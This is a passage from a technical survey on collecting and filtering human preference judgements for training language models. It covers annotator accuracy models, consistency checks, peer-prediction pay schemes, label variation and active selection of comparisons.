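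Agreement also can't show which side is right. Annotators who were right only 10%, 20% and 40% of the time would produce the same counts as in the example. The algorithm finds the sensible solution because it starts from the majority vote, which is reliable only if most annotators do better than chance.

### Adding annotators to the Bradley–Terry model

Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to judge the same item. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, removed this requirement for comparisons by building annotator accuracy into the Bradley–Terry model. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives every object $i$ a score $s_i$ and every annotator $k$ an accuracy $q_k$:

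$$\Pr(k \text{ chooses } i \text{ over } j) = q_k\,\sigma(s_i - s_j) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(s_j - s_i)$$

At a score difference of 4, an annotator with an accuracy of 0.9 chooses the higher-scored object 89% of the time, compared with 98% in the ordinary model. For someone who clicks at random, $q_k$ is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5 whatever the scores are, so their judgements don't affect the ranking. An annotator with an accuracy near 0 usually chooses the worse object, perhaps because they misread the instructions, and the model in effect reverses their choices. To fit the model, the algorithm starts with every accuracy set to 1, then alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the accuracies.

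Each object appears in many comparisons, so Crowd-BT can estimate an annotator's accuracy even if nobody else judged the same pairs. In a simulation with 4,000 judgements of 100 objects, it worked best when every judgement was of a different pair, ordering 95% of all object pairs correctly, compared with 89% when 400 pairs were judged ten times each.

The researchers also varied the annotators' average accuracy, using ten judgements on each of 400 pairs. The table shows the share of object pairs that each method ordered correctly. In the last column, the algorithm started from each annotator's results on five "gold" pairs with known answers.

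| Average accuracy | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT with gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |

When most annotators were wrong, Crowd-BT settled on the reversed solution and did worse than the ordinary model. Five known answers per annotator were enough to prevent this.

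The gain was much smaller with real people. Chen, Bennett and colleagues had 624 annotators make 12,728 judgements about which of two texts was harder to read, then compared the resulting rankings with known grade levels. Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The method had little to correct, since it rated about half of the annotators as perfect.

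Reading difficulty also comes closer to having a right answer than a choice between two poems does. A language model's response often appears in only one comparison, so Crowd-BT cannot connect it with other annotators' choices. The method suits leaderboards better because the same models recur in thousands of votes, and it might also help identify malicious voters there.

### Checks for single judgements

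When each pair has one judgement and responses don't recur, the developer has to build checks into the work. Showing an annotator the same pair twice, some days apart, reveals how often they contradict themselves. But someone who always clicks the left-hand response would pass every time. Swapping the two responses on the second showing exposes this habit, because the annotator then contradicts themselves on every repeat, but it doesn't expose someone who always picks the longer response. Each repeat also uses up a judgement that could have gone to a new pair.

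Removing inconsistent annotators can change what a model learns from a dataset. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority judgement on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by over 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Gold questions are comparisons with a known answer, such as a pair in which one response gets a simple fact wrong. They expose random clicking quickly, since someone guessing has only a 2% chance of getting at least 15 out of 20 right. But distinguishing an annotator who is 80% accurate from one who is 90% accurate takes about 130 questions, if the developer accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. Gold questions have to be clear-cut, so a good result is weak evidence about how the annotator handles close comparisons. Annotators who talk to one another may also learn to recognise the gold questions.

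Response times are easy to collect. At 250 words a minute, reading two 300-word responses takes over two minutes, so an annotator who chooses after five seconds can't have read both. The choice may still be right if one response opens with an obvious mistake. A long response time doesn't prove care, because the annotator may have been doing something else, and anyone who knows about the timer can wait before clicking.

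### How many checks does it take?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compared checks by an expert with repeated questions. In their model, an annotator pays attention to each comparison with probability $a$ and otherwise tosses a coin. If an expert labels the same comparisons, the two agree with probability

$$\frac{1+\bar c\,a}{2}, \qquad \text{where } \bar c \text{ is the average of } 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

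Here $p$ is the probability that an attentive annotator chooses a given response, and $p_e$ is the same probability for the expert. If both are 0.7 on every comparison, $\bar c$ is 0.16. A fully attentive annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, while an annotator who answers at random does so 50% of the time. Distinguishing full attention from 80% attention would take roughly 10,000 checks, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

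Real datasets contain clearer comparisons too. Liu and colleagues estimated $p$ for four of them, partly with reward models, and calculated the lowest error rate that any expert check could achieve. On three of the datasets, reducing errors to a reasonable level would take between 100 and 500 checks per annotator, even if the expert knew $p$ exactly. That is 10–50% of a week's work for an annotator who makes 1,000 judgements a week, so it might be just as practical for the company to hire the expert to do the annotation.

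When an annotator answers the same question twice, the two answers agree with probability $\frac{1+(1-\delta)a}{2}$, where $a$ is the annotator's level of attention and $\delta/2$ is the chance that an attentive annotator reverses their choice. If attentive annotators reverse 1% of their choices ($\delta = 0.02$), full attention ($a = 1$) gives 99% agreement and 80% attention ($a = 0.8$) gives 89%. Fewer than 60 repeated questions are enough to distinguish these two levels of attention. If attentive annotators reverse 10% of their choices ($\delta = 0.2$), about 200 are needed.

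The advantage therefore depends on $\delta$, for which Liu and colleagues tried a range of assumed values. The inconsistent PRISM ratings suggest that $\delta$ may not be negligible. A low score can also reflect either inattention or unstable preferences. An annotator who always pays attention but reverses 10% of their choices has the same expected consistency, 90%, as one with perfectly stable preferences who pays attention 80% of the time. The model also assumes that inattentive annotators choose by coin toss, so it leaves out people who follow a lazy but consistent rule.

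### Inferring attention from which model a user prefers

ChatGPT sometimes shows its users two responses and asks which they prefer. A company can't easily put questions with known answers into such conversations or ask people to choose again. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating the two responses with different models, or with different versions of one model. If one model or version is stronger, attentive users should choose its responses more often.

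Let $\mu$ be the average probability that a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model's response. A user with attentiveness $a$ then chooses it with probability

$$\tfrac12 + a\left(\mu - \tfrac12\right)$$

When $\mu$ is 0.74, the figure is 74% for a fully attentive user, 62% for one who is attentive half the time and 50% for one who chooses at random.

The estimation method resembles Dawid and Skene's. The algorithm starts with a guess at how attentiveness varies across users, then uses each user's choices to calculate how probable each level of attentiveness is for that user. It revises the overall distribution to fit these results and repeats the process. At the end, the company keeps only the choices of users who appear attentive enough.

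These choices don't reveal $\mu$ by themselves. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive, with $\mu$ at 0.6, or mostly inattentive ($a = 0.2$), with $\mu$ at 1. Cai and Li therefore assume in their analysis that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest estimating it from a few dozen comparisons labelled by experts, so the method still needs a small answer key. It can also misjudge users who ask different kinds of questions. If someone mostly asks questions that both models answer well, their $\mu$ might be 0.55, and the method would rate them only 21% attentive even if they read every word.

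Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. They used a reward model to generate the attentive choices and made the rest at random. They dropped the 20% of users with the lowest inferred attentiveness and trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO. The table gives the trained model's win rate against the same model before DPO. The last column shows the win rate when they selected users by true attentiveness.

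| Models that wrote the responses | $\mu$ | All users | Filtered | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B for both | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

As expected, the filter did not help when the same model wrote both responses. With the first pair of models, gains ranged from one to six percentage points across two sets of prompts and two distributions of attentiveness. The simulated users behave exactly as the method assumes, and real users might produce similar gains if they did too.

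When all users have the same $\mu$ and the same number of comparisons, ranking them by inferred attentiveness is equivalent to ranking them by how often they chose the stronger model. The company's filter therefore drops the users who most often preferred the weaker model, even if they read carefully and like that model's style.

### Paying for consistency

Annotators who know about the checks can adapt to them, so it matters how the checks affect pay. Liu and colleagues compared a bonus for passing a consistency threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the share of consistent answers. For each scheme, they calculated how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could observe attention directly. With $n$ checks, the shortfall shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for the bonus and like $1/n$ for proportional pay. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 divides the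 shortfall by about 2.3 under the bonus and by 4 under proportional pay.

The shortfall exists because annotators dislike risk. An attentive annotator may still earn less through bad luck, and the company has to compensate them for that risk. If annotators cared only about their average pay, the right proportional rate would remove the shortfall. But under either scheme, an annotator who always picks the longer response collects full pay.

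### Paying people for predicting one another

Peer prediction pays annotators according to how well their answers predict other people's. Paying for agreement alone doesn't work, because if everyone clicks on the left-hand response, everyone gets full pay. It also gives an annotator who likes an unpopular response a reason to hide that preference. Early schemes avoided these problems, but they required either the designer to know everyone's prior beliefs or annotators to predict others' answers as well as give their own.

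*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses only the annotators' choices, but it needs three items to compare. Suppose a prompt has three responses, X, Y and Z. Ana compares X with Y, Ben compares Z with Y, and Cara compares Z with X. When Ana chooses X, she gets a bonus if Ben chooses Z and a penalty if Cara chooses Z. When Ana chooses Y, she gets the bonus if Ben chooses Y and the penalty if Cara chooses X.

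If Ana actually prefers X to Y, then X is probably good and Y is probably poor, so Z is more likely to beat Y than to beat X. Suppose all quality rankings of the three responses are equally likely at first, and each person identifies the better of two responses 80% of the time. When Ana prefers X, there is a 56% chance that Ben chooses Z over Y and a 44% chance that Cara chooses Z over X. If the bonus and the penalty are one dollar each, Ana on average earns 12 cents by answering honestly, loses 12 cents by giving the opposite answer, and earns nothing by answering randomly.

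Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that Ana can't do better by answering differently as long as the others are honest. If everyone always clicks on the left, the bonus and the penalty cancel out. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they prefer, which pays the same. A few gold questions would expose that strategy.

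The proof covers only strategies that depend on an annotator's own preference, but annotators can also base their choices on other things they see, such as length. Suppose they all agree to choose the longer response. If X is longer than Y, Z has a two-in-three chance of being longer than Y and a one-in-three chance of being longer than X. Each annotator then earns 33 cents per comparison without reading anything, nearly three times the reward for honest work. Annotators may do this without any agreement, because length is an obvious shortcut.

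The scheme also assumes that people's choices are noisy versions of one shared ranking. If 30% of annotators have exactly the opposite taste to everyone else, and know it, they earn more by reporting what the majority would choose. Chen, Feng and Yu did find that honest reporting earned more than misreporting on real data about people's sushi preferences, which don't fit the assumptions perfectly. Developers would also need at least three responses to each prompt and up to six times as many comparisons.

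Guarantees for peer prediction usually concern average scores, but an annotator whose bonus depends on passing a threshold might prefer a strategy whose scores are lower on average but vary more. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) therefore look for rules under which honesty gives the best chance of exceeding any given score, and prove that their "enforced agreement" rule does this for questions with two possible answers. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, proves the same kind of guarantee for people who rank several items and are paid according to how many pairs they order the same way as a randomly chosen colleague. The tests used artificial rankings and the sushi data, not responses from language models.

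*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and uses the scores to build training pairs for methods such as DPO. According to the paper, the biggest practical barrier is the usual assumption that all participants share the same prior beliefs. The paper proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in those beliefs. Human annotators in a larger pool would still be tempted to choose by length, though, because each new annotator can see which response is longer.

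## When annotators disagree, is the disagreement error or information?

Peer prediction and Dawid and Skene's method both assume that careful annotators would mostly give the same answer, so both can penalise people for having an unusual preference. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argued against discarding disagreement when people really differ or several answers are plausible, and proposed a more neutral term for it, "human label variation".

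Whether a choice counts as a mistake depends partly on the instructions. If a developer's rubric tells annotators to prefer short answers, choosing a long one is an error. But the 3,603 people in five countries who contributed to the Community Alignment dataset were told to follow their own opinion, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). An annotator in that dataset isn't wrong just because most others chose differently.

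### What asking again can reveal

Disagreement has at least six causes, and they have different effects when the same person answers the same question again.

| Cause | Example | The second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | An annotator clicks without reading | Often changes, unless the annotator uses a fixed shortcut |
| Ambiguous prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other acts as one | Stays the same if the annotator reads the prompt the same way |
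| Equally good responses | Two correct answers of similar length and style | Changes about half the time |
| Different tastes | A 53-word and a 356-word answer about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | Stays the same |
| Different values | One response lists acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, and the other says there are none | Stays the same |
| No settled opinion | The annotator has never thought about the issue | May change, especially if the wording does |

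Repeating questions shows whether an annotator's choices are steady, but not why. An annotator who reverses half their choices may be careless, have no opinion or be comparing equally good responses. Allowing ties helps identify the equally good responses, and gold questions help expose carelessness. A steady annotator may have a firm taste or just a fixed reading of the instructions. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency check, so the developer would have to interview them or compare their answers on related questions.

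Studies of other annotation tasks suggest that people often agree with themselves more than with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were and saw some pairs again much later, in reverse order. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable, but agreement between annotators about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) let people choose several labels for the relationship between two sentences. They chose just one label in 83% of responses, which means that much of the variation came from differences between people rather than each person's uncertainty.

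Some of these differences may still be errors. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), which used a similar task, annotators explained their labels and later checked their own and their peers' explanations. After the self-checks, the 500 items still had an average of 1.50 different labels each. The peer checks reduced this to 1.28.

### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether annotators have preferences at all before deciding how to combine those preferences. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes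 to genuine preferences, and suggest a treatment for each type.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task or the scale | Fix the task or screen annotators |
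| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though sometimes a weakly formed one | Train on it and represent differences between people |

One proposal is to use four diagnostics: repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the responses, and compare answers to items that concern the same value. Poor consistency over time suggests a non-attitude, while sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. The estimated cost of repeating 5% of the items is an extra $250 on a $5,000 annotation job.

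They applied two of these diagnostics to existing datasets. The first was PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, built from the conversations of 1,500 people from 75 countries with 21 language models. Participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Of the 136 inconsistent cases that Ghafouri and colleagues found there, only 65 had an identical prompt and response, and 44 of those also came from the same model. They classified these 44 by hand:

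- 25 non-attitudes, such as the three conflicting scores for one reply to "Hello"
- 14 constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model
- 4 measurement artefacts, such as a score of 91 for a response that merely repeated the prompt
- 1 genuine but unsettled preference, about a model agreeing with a political statement

The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They coded a case as a non-attitude largely when they couldn't imagine what preference someone might have about the exchange, so it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk in that category. They also looked only at cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 57% share is not an estimate of how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

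Some of these cases may result from PRISM's design. After the opening turn, participants rated two responses from the same model, which could be identical. One of the 44 cases is a reply to "Do you want to change the topic?" in a conversation about slavery, and another is a reply to thanks for investment advice. Neither exchange is likely to have occurred in two separate conversations, so the participant probably saw both copies together and moved the sliders apart to pick a winner. The gap between the scores would then be arbitrary, but the person could still have a firm opinion of the answer. The three scores for "Hello" can't all come from one such screen, so at least one was given separately. Even that score may differ partly because of the slider, which Kirk and colleagues acknowledge adds noise to an individual's ratings.

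The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. About 5% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated one reactor prompt 100 and the other 0. But the average ratings for the reactor prompts also differed, at 80 and 65, so the wording had a systematic effect. One prompt mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, so some annotators may reasonably have seen them as different requests.

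An annotator who answers inconsistently may still have a preference. Suppose an annotator would choose response A over B on 75% of occasions, which is a margin of 1.1 in the Bradley–Terry model. Two of their answers to the same question would match with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$, compared with 0.5 for someone with no preference. Telling these two people apart by how often their answers match would take about 170 repeated questions of this kind, with a 5% risk of error in each direction. Yet the first person's choices contain useful information, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on them can be defensible.

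### Who does the filter remove?

The most striking claim by Ghafouri and colleagues is the one about PluriHarms, that removing the least consistent annotators changed 18.6% of the majority harm judgements and moved average ratings by over 13 points. The filter behind this claim does not use repeated questions. It sorts the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates for each annotator

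$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme}}{\text{expected variance in random sets of the annotator's ratings}}$$

A careful annotator can have a ratio near 1, which is supposed to indicate weak or absent preferences. An annotator who rates every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 20 has a ratio of 0, the best possible. Another who reads each prompt closely and, in both themes, rates the mild ones 20 and the severe ones 90 has a ratio of about 1. Li and colleagues deliberately generated prompts ranging from benign to clearly harmful within each theme, so the second annotator may be doing what the task requires.

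Annotators with below-median inconsistency gave higher harm ratings, and the correlation between inconsistency and mean rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgements. The pattern would also appear if some annotators rated almost anything on a dangerous subject as harmful, because this would raise their average rating and lower their inconsistency ratio. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to remove a particular demographic group. It does tend to remove lenient annotators, possibly including some careful ones.

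The headline numbers also overstate the filter's effect. The 13.19-point figure is the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. To count changed classifications, the researchers repeatedly sampled five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Compared with sampling from all annotators, sampling only from the more consistent half changed the majority for 17 of the 150 prompts, and sampling only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The 18.6% appears to come from adding the two, but only the 17 changes, or 11%, come from filtering out inconsistent annotators. Some of those might also occur with a random half.

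Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. Their case for asking some questions twice doesn't depend on this filter, and answers to repeated questions would be a fairer basis for removing annotators.

### What do annotators disagree about?

In preference data for language models, much of the visible disagreement concerns style. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the team that developed the truncated influence function) examined two datasets with several judgements per pair: MultiPref, with four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five for each of 12,000. It counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. HelpSteer2's original public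 release left out the most disputed examples.

Three of the researchers read 50 divided pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely reasons, often more than one per pair.

| Likely reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
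| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. They inferred the reasons from the text without asking the annotators, and their categories don't include carelessness. If four annotators each clicked wrongly on 10% of otherwise clear pairs, at least one would disagree with the others on 34% of them. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so it would be easy to find a plausible reason even for an accidental click. Asking annotators the same questions again would show how many of the dissenters stood by their choices.

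Ordinary reward models' scores don't show which pairs of responses divided annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated helpfulness ratings. On held-out pairs where annotators agreed, its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 on average. The difference was still 1.34 when annotators had strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 when most saw a tie. Using small score differences to identify divided pairs gave an AUC between 0.40 and 0.49 for every standard model they tried, where chance is 0.5. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority label didn't help.

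### Seventy for brief, thirty for detailed

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two answers about the necklace. Seventy prefer the brief one and thirty the detailed one, and each would make the same choice if asked again, so there is no label noise. A developer who records only the majority vote trains the reward model as if everyone preferred the brief answer.

Training on all 100 judgements preserves the split at first. The best-fitting margin satisfies $\sigma(m) = 0.7$, so $m = \ln(7/3) = 0.85$. But the margin would be the same if every annotator were undecided and chose the brief answer 70% of the time, so the developer can't tell from the margin whether the annotators form two groups with different preferences or a single undecided group.

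The thirty lose out when the developer optimises the language model. At DPO's optimum, the implicit margin is also 0.85, which multiplies the odds of the brief answer by $e^{0.85/\beta}$, or about 4,800 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the language model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it gives the brief one more than 99.9% of the time afterwards.

Setting $\beta$ to 1 would make the model give the brief answer 70% of the time and the detailed one 30%. If the model doesn't know what each user likes, this satisfies fewer people than always giving the brief answer ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ instead of 70%), although it looks fairer. If it knew each user's preference, it could give everyone the answer they like.

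Data valuation can also exclude the minority. With the one-parameter calculation from the rhyme example, the influence scores are:

| Who supplies the validation judgements | Each "brief" judgement | Each "detailed" judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer brief answers | +0.43 | −1.0 |
| People who prefer detailed answers | −1.0 | +2.33 |

A developer who validates against the majority and removes every harmful judgement would delete all thirty minority judgements. If the developer instead values each one against its own group, all 100 judgements are helpful. The minority's judgements then have more than five times the influence of the majority's, because the pooled model predicts the minority's choices poorly.

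### Ways to keep both views

One alternative is to predict the distribution of judgements. Zhang and colleagues give each response a mean score and a variance, so the difference between two responses' scores also has a distribution. They count a difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie and one above 1.5 as a strong preference. If the difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will see a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that 20% will see a tie, 23% will strongly prefer one response and 23% will strongly prefer the other. An ordinary reward model would score the two responses equally in both cases.

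The distributional models predicted annotators' choices about as accurately as standard models and were better at finding pairs that divided annotators. Their AUC for finding these pairs was 0.62 on MultiPref, and the best model reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Those scores are still too low for removing divided pairs automatically. A predicted distribution also doesn't show which users prefer which response.

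Modelling annotators as groups can supply that information. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends the approach of Dawid and Skene by estimating one true label per group for each item, along with how often each annotator ignores it. The paper tests this on 150 simulated annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, with five labels per item. As the two groups disagreed on more items, methods that assume one true label per item got more of the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of the minority's labels. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar method without groups. But the simulated groups had no internal disagreement. Also, with five labels per item, about a third of the items would have no minority annotator, so NUTMEG has to infer the minority's view of them from other items.

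Real groups are harder to define. Li and colleagues found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variance in harm ratings, or 7% when they included interactions between traits. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain. Adapting safety models to individual annotators significantly improved predictions but left much room for improvement. Such models need enough judgements from each person and can't help with a user who has given none. Grouping people by their past choices might be a useful compromise.

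### Acting on one answer

A deployed model has to give some answer, even when people disagree. Kirk and colleagues estimated that people in their US sample would choose the most popular model's response at most 45% of the time if they saw it beside responses from three random models. A company that offers only one model will therefore disappoint many users, but it can decide whose feedback to use. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everyone. When all 100 were white, average satisfaction across the US sample tended to be higher than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off.

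Keeping every dissenting judgement doesn't protect minorities either. Suppose 5% of annotators prefer detailed answers, and 100 of 1,000 judgements are random clicks. About 50 of the random clicks will favour the detailed answer, as will about 45 of the 900 genuine judgements. More than half of the judgements favouring detail are then noise, compared with about 6% of the rest. Ivey and colleagues found the same problem in simulations, where raising the share of careless labels from zero to 25% lowered accuracy for the minority by about four percentage points on average. The developer needs to filter out careless work by a test other than disagreement with the majority, such as repeating questions within each group.

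Differences in taste leave the most room for compromise. A model can give a short answer about the necklace and offer more detail, or ask what the user wants. But current evaluation methods may discourage such compromises. Zhang and colleagues identified the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge. Six of these prompts had a response that asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and five of those responses lost.

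Personalisation is less appropriate when people disagree about whether a request is dangerous, because the consequences may affect someone other than the user. The developer then has to choose one policy. Unlike a single reward score, a record of how annotators split would at least show how many of them object to that policy.

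## Which comparison should be put to an annotator next?

With active selection, a developer chooses comparisons before paying annotators to judge them, which can avoid spending money on judgements that would later be filtered out. The developer scores candidate comparisons, sends only the most promising ones to annotators, retrains the reward model on the answers and repeats the cycle. The scores can depend on the two responses and the current model, but not on the label, which does not exist yet.

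### How much an answer can reveal

Most selection rules build on Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer pins down an unknown parameter. Suppose a reward model multiplies one feature of a response, such as its length, by a parameter $\eta$. If two responses differ by $\Delta\phi$ in that feature, the margin is $\eta\,\Delta\phi$ and the annotator chooses the first response with probability $p = \sigma(\eta\,\Delta\phi)$. The log-probability of the answer has slope $(1-p)\Delta\phi$ with respect to $\eta$ if the annotator chooses the first response and $-p\,\Delta\phi$ if they choose the second. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope:

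$$I = p\,(1-p)^2\Delta\phi^2 + (1-p)\,p^2\Delta\phi^2 = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi^2$$

With $\Delta\phi$ set to 1, this is the information about the margin itself. Label noise reduces it. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flip at random, the recorded label favours the first response with probability $q = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$, and the information about the margin becomes

$$I_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{q(1-q)}$$

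| $p$ | Information, no noise | Information, 20% of labels flipped | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.015 | 17% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 | 2% |

The standard error of an estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Estimating a margin with a standard error of 0.2 therefore takes 100 clean answers at $p = 0.5$, about 280 at 0.9 and about 2,500 at 0.99. If 20% of labels are flipped, the first two figures rise to about 280 and 1,650. The increase is larger for clear comparisons because annotators rarely prefer the weaker response, so most recorded choices of it are mistakes.

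The information from a comparison also depends on the feature difference $\Delta\phi$, so comparisons with $p$ closest to 0.5 are not always the most informative. Two nearly identical responses have $p$ close to 0.5 and $\Delta\phi$ close to zero, so the answer gives almost no information about $\eta$. If $\eta$ is 1, a feature difference of 0.1 gives 0.0025 units of information, a difference of 1 gives 0.20, and a difference of 5 gives 0.17. The maximum, 0.44, occurs at a difference of 2.4, where the model already predicts the answer with 92% confidence. If 20% of labels are flipped, the most informative comparison has a predicted probability of about 84%.

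### Rules for choosing

Uncertainty sampling picks the comparisons with $p$ closest to 0.5 and ignores the feature difference. It needs only the current model's score for each response.

Optimal experimental design uses the whole formula. A real reward model has thousands of features, so $\Delta\phi$ is a vector and each comparison contributes a matrix, $p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$. D-optimality, the most common version, means choosing the comparisons that maximize the determinant of the summed matrices, which shrinks the volume of uncertainty about the parameters. Suppose a developer has collected 40 units of information about how much annotators care about length and 2 about rhyme, a determinant of 80. A comparison that adds 0.25 units about length raises the determinant to 80.5, while one that adds only 0.1 about rhyme raises it to 84, so the developer should ask about rhyme.

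The matrix for a model with 4,096 features has about 17 million entries, which is manageable, but it is impossible to try every batch of 500 comparisons from 20,000 to find the best one. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) approximate the best batch by calculating, for each comparison, how much the determinant would change if that comparison had slightly more weight, then taking the comparisons with the largest effect. They apply the method to the last layer of a small network that reads a language model's embeddings. Retraining this network on 10,000 judgements takes a few minutes. The method treats the features as fixed, although they change when the network learns, and Liu and colleagues note in their statistical survey that the quality of such local approximations has not been fully studied.

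Expected information gain is the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters. One can estimate it by training several reward models and comparing their predictions. Suppose every model gives each of two goldfish poems a 0.5 chance of being preferred. The average prediction has an entropy of one bit, but so does each model's own prediction, so the expected gain, which is the difference, is zero. For another pair, half the models give the first poem a 0.9 chance and half give it 0.1. The average is again 0.5, with an entropy of one bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The answer would therefore provide 0.53 bits of information about which models are right. Uncertainty sampling based on the average prediction would rank the two pairs equally.

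A simpler rule is to pick the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most. Training ten complete reward models takes ten times as much compute as training one, so developers often train several small output networks on top of one shared language model. Calculating exact information gain for a batch also takes a lot of computation, because ten questions with two possible answers each can be answered in 1,024 different combinations.

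Developers can choose the annotator as well as the question. The survey describes models in which annotator $j$ has a parameter $\beta_j$ for how closely their choices follow the reward scores, so that $p = \sigma(\beta_j m)$. Each answer then provides $\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)$ of information about the margin $m$. At a margin of zero, an annotator with $\beta = 1$ provides four times as much information as one with $\beta = 0.5$ (0.25 against 0.0625). At a margin of 4, the first annotator provides less (0.018 against 0.026), because their answer is almost certain in advance. So sending every question to the most consistent annotator isn't always best, at least if the developer knows each $\beta_j$.

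Liu and colleagues describe a "dual" method that chooses conversations and annotators together by D-optimality. With 20,000 comparisons and 50 annotators, there are a million combinations to score, though each takes little computation. Estimating $\beta_j$ without an answer key is a bigger problem, because someone with unusual tastes could get a low estimate and then receive few questions.

### Spending the budget on ties

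*Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling* (2019) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty (from a lack of knowledge) from aleatoric uncertainty (from randomness in the outcome), and recommends requesting labels where epistemic uncertainty is high. Ordinary uncertainty sampling does not separate the two, so it can keep choosing pairs that people are indifferent between.

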